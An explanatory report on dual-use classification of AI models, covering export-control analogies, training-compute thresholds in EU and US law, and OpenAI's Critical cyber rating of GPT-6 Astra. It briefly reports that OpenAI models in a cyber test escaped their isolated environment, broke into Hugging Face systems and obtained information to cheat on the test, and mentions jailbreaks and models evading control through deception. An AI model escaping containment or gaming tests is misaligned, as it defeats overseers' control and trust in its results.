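# Dual-use capability classifications for AI systems and the gap between label and function

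## What a dual-use classification is and what it can measure

A technology is dual-use if people can use it both for legitimate purposes and to cause serious harm. A dual-use classification for AI sorts systems by how much they could help someone mount a cyberattack, build a biological weapon or do comparable damage. A system's category determines the duties or limits its developer faces, such as tests it must run or customers it may not serve. These classifications appear in laws, export rules and AI companies' safety policies.

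A hospital's security staff can use a model that finds software flaws to repair the hospital's systems, and a criminal gang can use the same model to break into them. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, treats this as normal for general-purpose models. An AI agent that detects zero-days, meaning flaws unknown to those who could fix them, helps or harms society depending on who controls it.

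### Defining a controlled thing by its properties or by its purpose

The term comes from export control. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a committee, CoCom, to coordinate limits on sales to the Soviet bloc. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996, and its 42 member states now keep a common list of goods and technologies whose export they control through national law. For US officials, "dual use" was partly an administrative convenience. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Dual use exports* (2001) used it to distinguish items with both civil and strategic uses from weapons, which other agencies license. The current US wording, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, includes terrorism alongside military uses. EU law refers only to civil and military purposes, according to EUR-Lex's summary, *Dual-use export controls*.

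In *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (2016), Harris, Acton and Lin identify two kinds of definition of dual-use technology, one based on the technology's inherent characteristics and the other on its context and users. The choice between them matters a good deal for enforcement.

Control lists rest on characteristics. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), a digital computer is a controlled item if its "adjusted peak performance" exceeds 70 weighted teraFLOPS. The exporter works this out as

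$$\text{APP} = \sum_i W_i R_i$$

where $R_i$ is the peak rate at which processor $i$ adds and multiplies numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions of operations per second. The weight $W_i$ is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other. A machine with ten vector processors, each running at 8 trillion operations per second, scores 72 and needs attention from the export office. Ten ordinary processors of the same speed score 24. Nobody has to know what the buyer wants the machine for, which is the great merit of the method. But the score is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure, and it can miss: a processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers scores zero, however fast it is with shorter ones.

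A list can also be too broad. *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope*, a 2025 essay by Håvard Rustad Markussen in *Issues in Science and Technology*, recounts the case of a Norwegian professor who gave four Iranian doctoral candidates access to a scanning electron microscope, an instrument found in materials laboratories all over the world. Norwegian law lists it because it can also be used to study the aluminium alloys in centrifuges that enrich nuclear material. A district court sentenced the professor to eight months in prison. A higher court acquitted him because the work was basic research and the knowledge was already public, but by then the case had lasted four years and ended his academic career. Markussen calls the dual-use label increasingly arbitrary and would replace it with a risk assessment in each case. The acquittal rested on exceptions already in the law, so the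 case is a stronger argument against the order in which the authorities asked their questions than against lists themselves.

The entry on the Wassenaar list closest to the flaw-finding model is "intrusion software", roughly, software that gets past a device's protections. In 2013, member states added controls on the tools that generate, command or deliver intrusion software and on the technology for developing it, but not on the software itself, as Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* points out. When the US Commerce Department proposed to adopt the entries in 2015, it received almost 300 comments. Many warned that the text could cripple legitimate security research; a researcher who reports a flaw often has to explain how an attacker would exploit it. The United States then renegotiated the entries at Wassenaar. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information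 Security Controls* (2021) sets out the result, which adds a test of purpose to the technical definition. Technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" is exempt, and most other exports need no individual licence unless the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a system without its owner's permission.

The Chemical Weapons Convention classifies toxic chemicals by their intended purpose. Under Article II, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for purposes the treaty does not prohibit and the "types and quantities" fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. The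 Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that chlorine, which waterworks use as a disinfectant, is a chemical weapon when someone releases it to kill people. It adds that the drafters chose this criterion to cover chemicals that nobody had yet developed. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* confirms that a chemical on no list can be a chemical weapon.

Inspectors use the Convention's lists to decide where to look, but the OPCW (2019) edition of the annex states that the lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The treaty defines chemical weapons by their purpose, and inspectors verify compliance by checking physical properties. This works because intent leaves physical evidence. For example, a laboratory that needs a gram of nerve-agent precursor would have to explain why it holds a tonne.

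### Why general-purpose AI strains both methods

The number of copies a user has of a flaw-finding model doesn't show whether they are a defender or an attacker, because either needs only one copy of the same file. The closest equivalent to a suspicious quantity is a log of what the user pointed the model at, which exists only if someone keeps it.

Most models that find flaws have no single purpose. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) quotes the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The same model can look for flaws and draft letters. Asking what the model is for therefore doesn't help a regulator, although asking what a particular customer wants it for may still help.

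Technical properties are little better. Nobody can read a model's abilities from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, the way they can read a processor's speed from a data sheet. Developers learn what a model can do by testing it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026), the AI company Anthropic did not train its Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, and the model's skill at finding flaws arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

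Lawmakers have mostly not defined AI by its capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts "generative AI" in 27 legal definitions, "large language model" in 13 and "general-purpose AI" in only eight, and concludes that the definitions describe outputs instead. A system that finds software flaws and one that writes children's stories both generate text, so a definition based on outputs puts them in the same class.

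A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined a "dual-use foundation model" by broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters, and high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. The order also covered models that could easily be modified to reach that performance. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Schuett, Williams and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 180 public models already met the criteria for size and training method. It also warned that developers might not be able to tell whether a model's performance was "high" enough to count. The order set no numerical threshold for performance, the criterion that mattered, and the criteria that were easy to apply selected too many models.

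The same weights hold a model's useful and harmful skills, so a developer that cannot give different users different access must release both or neither. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) says that training separate models for different users would be ideal but is prohibitively expensive at the frontier. Its own method, GRAM, isolates dual-use abilities within one model, but was tested only on models of up to 5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Export control has moved in stages from chips to weights to whole models, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces, and still faces the difficulty of separating useful from harmful uses.

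### Four things a label may describe

Suppose a company labels its model for finding software flaws "high risk for cyberattacks". The label could refer to the model's full capability, its behaviour as deployed, the uses its terms permit or what people do with it, and these can differ almost completely.

Full capability is what the model can do when testers make a serious effort to bring it out, which is called elicitation. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, notes that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise. A tester who pastes in one file and asks once may get nothing, while the same model may produce a working exploit when given the whole program, a debugger and a thousand attempts. A success therefore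 proves that the model has the ability, but a tester who fails may just have stopped too early.

Deployed behaviour is what the model does for an ordinary user with its safeguards in place. The safeguards are refusals that the company has trained into the model, safety filters (separate AI systems that block or reroute risky requests) and checks on who holds the account. A model that finds software flaws might explain a flaw to anyone but refuse to write the code that exploits it. The model is still capable of writing that code, and a jailbreak, a way of prompting that the safeguards fail to stop, can get it to do so. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the filters and account checks.

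The terms of use set what customers are permitted to do, and breaking them takes no technical skill. They might allow customers to scan only their own systems, much as the US export rule depends on the owner's authorisation.

Actual use is the hardest to observe. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The report also found that harmful cyber uses are difficult to restrict without slowing defenders, who need the same skill. Harm can occur even without a hostile user. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS reports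 that, by OpenAI's preliminary account, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test.

Arguments about classification often confuse a model's capability with its effects after launch. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports a sceptical argument that the alarm about Claude Mythos Preview was exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without causing a catastrophe. The benchmark scores are evidence about capability, but the absence of a catastrophe is evidence about safeguards, what attackers chose to do and how quickly defenders worked, and would be compatible with a very capable model.

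Judging how dangerous a capability is also requires measuring uplift, which is what a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm over the tools that person already has. Musheno compares this to a ladder on which every actor already has some rungs, such as money, expertise or equipment, and AI supplies some of the missing ones. The flaw-finder might give a novice new skills, but give an expert team mainly speed. The choice of outcome to measure matters just as much. In one biology study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect on completing the multistage work itself, though it used models from mid-2025 and models have improved a good deal since then. A classifier who read only the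 first study would draw the line in a different place from one who read only the second.

### Kinds of threshold

A threshold is the point on a scale where stricter duties begin. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes four kinds.

A compute threshold classifies a model by the amount of arithmetic used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have set thresholds at 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, respectively. Compute is easy to measure, and models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. But a small, efficiently trained model that finds software flaws can fall below the threshold while a large harmless model exceeds it. The Forum would use compute at best as an initial filter.

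A capability threshold is an ability that would pose an unacceptable risk if the developer added no safeguards. For a model that finds software flaws, it might be the ability to discover and exploit zero-days in well-defended systems without expert help. Such a threshold is a more direct measure of danger than compute, but it doesn't account for who will use the model or how.

Outcome thresholds start with a result that must not happen and the scenarios that could lead to it. The developer might describe a gang shutting down a hospital network and then test whether the model could "uniquely enable" that attack. The word "uniquely" matters a lot, because if a rival's model would serve the gang equally well, neither model uniquely enables the attack.

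A risk threshold limits the probability and size of a harm. Aviation regulators set such limits on the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, using long accident records that have no equivalent in AI development. The Forum therefore regards capability thresholds, the most common kind in company frameworks, as an effective compromise. Its members would have to meet any stricter standard, but Schuett and colleagues, at a nonprofit research centre, also advised against basing release decisions on comparisons of risk estimates with risk thresholds. Their version of a capability threshold includes adequate mitigations as well as abilities, so the release decision depends on both.

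### Five questions for any classification

The comparison here covers what each scheme classifies, what measure it uses, where it draws the line, what follows from crossing that line, and who checks. The older schemes are fairly definite on these points, and their answers appear beside those a company might give for the flaw-finding model.

| | Wassenaar entry on computers | Chemical Weapons Convention | Flaw-finding model (illustration) |
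|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A digital computer | A toxic chemical in someone's possession | The weights, or a product built on them |
| Measure | Adjusted peak performance | Intended purpose, with type and quantity as evidence | Tests of finding and exploiting flaws |
| Line | 70 weighted teraFLOPS | Any purpose outside the permitted ones | Exploits zero-days in well-defended systems without expert help |
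| Consequence | Export controls | Prohibition | Stronger safeguards, vetted customers or no release |
| Who checks | National export authorities | Member states and international inspectors | The company, sometimes with outside testers |

The object being classified is obvious for a computer or a drum of chemicals, but for AI it is a choice, and the other answers depend on it. Suppose the company sells its flaw-finder as two variants, one with a filter against writing exploits and one without. A label on the weights covers both variants, while a label on each product can put them in different classes. A tester needs access with the safeguards off to check the label on the weights, and needs the product exactly as customers receive it to check a product label.

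## Training compute as a legal dividing line

Lawmakers have mostly singled out powerful AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union and California have compute thresholds in force, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the US federal government had one from October 2023 to January 2025. In all four cases, the drafters were worried about what a model can do and chose compute as a proxy for it.

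### The revoked US definition

The 2023 order that defined a "dual-use foundation model" came from President Biden. Its text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), covered serious risks to the economy and public health as well as to security, and gave three examples:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
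- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets;
- allowing a model to evade human control through deception or obfuscation.

The weapons example is about uplift to people who lack expertise. The cyber example applies to any attacker, and the control example applies even without one.

A model met the definition even if its developer supplied it with technical safeguards against misuse of the dangerous abilities. The label therefore described the model's full capability, and a company could not move its model out of the class by training it to refuse.

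The order required the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions under which a model had to be reported. Until those were set, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The order gave no reason for the thousandfold difference, but biological models are much smaller than leading language models, and a single threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would have excluded them. Developers of models above these thresholds had to give the government their training plans, their measures for protecting the weights and the results of adversarial tests, but they did not need permission to release the models.

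President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. A 2026 order created a category of "covered frontier models", for which the government keeps the cyber threshold secret.

### The European presumption

The EU AI Act classifies a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) accordingly describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models by their capabilities. In practice, classification relies on the presumption in the European Commission's *Article 51* that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

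A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads these rules, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret them authoritatively.

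The guidelines let a provider argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider carries the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The Commission considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and gives weight to how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Like the US order, it doesn't accept safeguards as a ground for rebuttal. The duties apply while the Commission decides. If it agrees with the provider, they end, but the provider has to notify again if the facts change substantially.

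The claim a provider has to disprove changes over time, because its model is compared with the most advanced models on the date of notification. Two identical models notified two years apart could therefore be classified differently, even though they would be equally useful to an attacker.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10<sup>25</sup>, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. This power lets the Act cover an efficient model that falls below the threshold, but only if someone notices it. The criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, compute, benchmark results and the model's reach in the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must wait at least six months after designation to ask for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

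The European Commission considers a company that modifies another company's model to be its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which for a model with systemic risk is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The Commission reasons that a change on that scale will significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or risk. Its *General FAQ* expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. However, small changes can also alter risk, since a developer can weaken a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that compute.

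The EU amended the Act in 2026 but left this compute threshold unchanged. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July and mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the regulation did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August, the Commission has also been able to fine providers that fail to comply (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

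### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in the legislation database AGORA, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations. The count includes operations used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments.

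Unlike the EU's presumption, California's compute threshold is conclusive. A developer cannot rebut it by showing that its model is weak, and no official can designate a dangerous model below it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill excluded foundation models below the threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. The Department of Technology will instead make annual recommendations to the legislature, the first by 1 January 2027. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need another law.

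New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version the State Senate passed in 2025 covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also counted a model as a frontier model if it was distilled from another frontier model, meaning trained on that model's outputs, at a compute cost above $5 million.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed that definition and adopted California's, which has no clause on distillation. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the same $500 million revenue test now determines who counts as a large developer. The change makes compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, but it removed the only provision in these laws that covered abilities passed from one model to another.

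### The estimate for two models

The Commission's guidelines give an approximation for large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every token, a word or piece of a word:

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

Here $C$ is training compute in FLOP, $P$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

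Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 15.6 trillion training tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

The Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, needs more care. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion of them active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Only the active parameters do any arithmetic, so they are the ones to count:

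$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

Using the total parameter count in the formula by mistake would give 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

The guidelines also allow an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its own examples, that comes to about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. This is about 50% higher than the estimate from the other method, probably because actual utilisation was lower than 50%, but both estimates put DeepSeek-V3 well below 10<sup>25</sup>.

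| Line | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>) | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>) |
|---|---|---|
| EU indication of a general-purpose model, 10<sup>23</sup> | Above | Above |
| EU presumption of systemic risk, 10<sup>25</sup> | Above, by a factor of 3.8 | Below, at a third of the line |
| Executive Order 14110, general interim line, 10<sup>26</sup> | Below | Below |
| California and New York, 10<sup>26</sup> | Below | Below |

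Both models came out before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so the table shows where the legal thresholds fall, not the duties either company had at launch.

The European presumption covers only Llama, the weaker of the two models by the test results in DeepSeek's report. The models tied on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 88.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 88.6% for Llama. DeepSeek-V3 led by 59% to 51% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 42% to 25% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real bugs in open-source software. None of these tests measures help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Still, repairing unfamiliar code draws on some of the skills needed to exploit it, and DeepSeek-V3 was clearly ahead on that test with less than a tenth of the compute.

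### Why compute and ability come apart

Better algorithms are part of the explanation. Mixture-of-experts designs get more performance from each operation, and developers have also improved their data and training methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that pace continued for another three years, performance that took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup>. A fixed line would then exempt models far more capable than those it exempted at the start.

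That average may not apply to every model, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the historical gain came from changes that help mainly at large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. This suggests that the line is weakening fastest for developers who already have a lot of compute.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, can add a lot of ability for little compute. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the base model behind DeepSeek-V3. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, DeepSeek-V3 scored 39% and R1 scored 80%. According to the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in 2025, the additional training took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly a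 twentieth of what DeepSeek-V3 had taken. The EU and the two states all count this compute, but they weight every FLOP equally, although a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add as much ability as many FLOP of pre-training.

The totals exclude the compute a model uses at run time, when it answers a question. DeepSeek tested R1-Zero, a sister model trained by reinforcement learning alone, on the same examination. It scored 71% with one attempt per problem and 87% when the testers took the most common answer from 64 attempts. The weights and training compute were identical in both tests. A user searching for software flaws can use run-time compute in a similar way, by running the model many times and checking which attempts work, and that compute will not count toward any training threshold.

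Distillation can give a model trained with little compute some of the abilities of a stronger one. DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open models on about 800,000 samples, most of them worked solutions from R1. One with about seven billion parameters scored 56% on the examination, well above DeepSeek-V3, although its whole training history comes to a little under 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by the formula. It would not match DeepSeek-V3 for general knowledge, and a mathematics contest is a narrow test, but many dangerous skills are also narrow.

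The guidelines exclude the parent model's training compute from the distilled model's total. They count the compute used to generate training samples, including discarded ones, unless the resulting data are public. Excluding the parent's compute is reasonable, because a distilled model that was cheap to train would otherwise be assigned a frontier model's entire compute total, and its developer would face duties it could not meet. New York's abandoned clause was a sensible compromise because it covered distilled models only above a cost that a hobbyist would never reach.

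Legal tests can also miss a model because its training data are narrow. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The formula gives about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is more than 20 times the biological threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump had rescinded a month earlier, but a small fraction of California's threshold. Evo 2 would not meet the EU's indicative test for a general-purpose model either, because that test covers models that generate language, or images or video from text. Its developers voluntarily excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, which probably affects how dangerous the model is more than any compute total does.

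Mistakes in the other direction are less dangerous but have become common. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by June 2025. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Recital 111 of the Act (Mishcon de Reya's copy) already calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve and for supplementing it with benchmarks.

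The US threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is nearer to the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Even at this scale, models trained with more compute are not reliably better. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, because it put more effort into the stages after pre-training.

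### Whether a compute line is still worth having

The best argument for a compute threshold is that it can be applied before a model is finished. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out that developers have to plan and allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends whether they will cross a threshold. A regulator can then ask for security measures during training, whereas a capability threshold can't be applied until there is a model to test.

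Compute is also fairly easy for providers to estimate, which is partly why the European Commission regards it as the most suitable measure at present, despite calling it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The Commission asks only for accuracy within 30%. A company that tests its model halfheartedly will find fewer dangerous abilities, but this won't lower its compute estimate. Outsiders may be able to check the estimate from hardware and electricity use, and California has told its Department of Technology to consider how far people other than the developer can verify any new definition.

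Compute thresholds also spare small firms, since few companies can afford 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The California legislature gave this as a reason for focusing on frontier models. Exempting smaller developers is sound only if the danger remains confined to those models, and the legislature itself doubted that it would.

Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work. It proposes thresholds that move with the field and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. A moving threshold would address the growing number of unremarkable models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It would not help with DeepSeek-V3, which was already below the threshold, and raising the threshold would leave more such models below it.

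*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends a more limited role for compute, as an initial filter for deciding which models deserve closer scrutiny. Compute alone would not determine which safeguards a developer needs. This is much the same as the Frontier Model Forum's view, and it answers most of the objections about harmless models above the line, because a weak model that crosses it would undergo some tests and then face no further requirements. The EU's rebuttal procedure comes fairly close to this, although a provider must meet the full set of duties while it waits for a decision.

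The filter is less effective against dangerous models below the threshold, because they are never tested. The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold and require less of the developers who cross it. A threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have covered DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and Evo 2, and the distilled seven-billion-parameter model would have fallen just below it. More developers would have to run tests, but the burden would be tolerable if the tests were short and developers had no further duties when the tests found nothing. Current laws attach substantial duties to a fairly high threshold, which makes lowering it politically difficult.

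California and New York already have a kind of second stage. A large developer above the compute line has to define and assess its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and describe them in its published framework. The laws list the dangers, including cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight and expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but each company decides where to set the thresholds.

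## How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and how other companies draw their lines

OpenAI sets its capability thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*. The second version (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning work that speeds up AI research. Its two tiers are High, which calls for stronger safeguards before release, and Critical, which calls for them during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leaders decide.

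GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is the first model the company has rated Critical. The rating is for cybersecurity. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry, and found that it fell short of High in self-improvement.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and it also rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

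Inside OpenAI, this statement about missing evidence had much the same effect as a finding. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with tools, including during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work being monitored.

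The rating caused only part of the delay that summer. OpenAI also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, an incident that did not involve Astra. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. During these weeks the company decided that the framework needed work, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

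On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI went from saying it "cannot rule out" the Critical threshold to finding that Astra met it. It released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity and the most capable model it has broadly deployed.

OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model in the top tier, Critical, if the company judges that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judged that Astra's did. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and safety filters add another layer of protection. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first, with plans to add an access level for approved defenders called Daybreak Blue. The Critical label therefore describes what Astra's weights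 can do, but the product most customers use will refuse to do much of it.

### The evidence for the cyber rating

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The zero-day condition is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many "hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them without human help. The attack condition is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. A hardened system has extra defences against intrusion. OpenAI did not state which condition Astra met, but it said in its summary that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, which closely follows the zero-day condition.

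The headline score is the weakest part of the case. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives the source code, a short description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has to turn the flaw into a working exploit. It has five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earns full marks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. But because the testers supply the flaws, a perfect score doesn't show that the model can find flaws on its own.

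The score may also be inflated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document that reports the model's safety tests, describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by exploiting a different one it recalled. Testers call this contamination, which means that material related to the test has leaked into the training data, so the model can use what it remembers instead of reasoning through the task.

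OpenAI responded by assembling a new test set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws, all disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cut-off. Astra still took control of the engine far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. During the test, it also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit. Nobody had asked it to find new flaws, so these two are better evidence for the zero-day condition than its score.

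*Path to Astra* notes that the published exploit results reflect Daybreak Blue access rather than the default product. That is the right setting for measuring full capability, because ordinary refusals would have hidden some of it, but a customer with a standard account could not reproduce the results.

The expert-led tests come closest to the wording of the zero-day condition. OpenAI's security researchers tested Astra on hardened versions of a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (other AI agents working under its direction).

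Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts realised that this build of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control of the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI has reported the flaws to the products' maintainers but has not named the products, since some systems may still be unpatched. Withholding the names is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well defended the targets were.

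Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports more mixed results in the same system card. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included zero-days affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular also ran ten long attack scenarios, which come closest to testing the attack condition. Astra completed nine of them at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average.

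OpenAI's successful tests still count despite Irregular's failed ones, because a success is stronger evidence than a failure. The expert-led tests covered two products, and it is unclear whether that counts as "many" because neither condition specifies a number.

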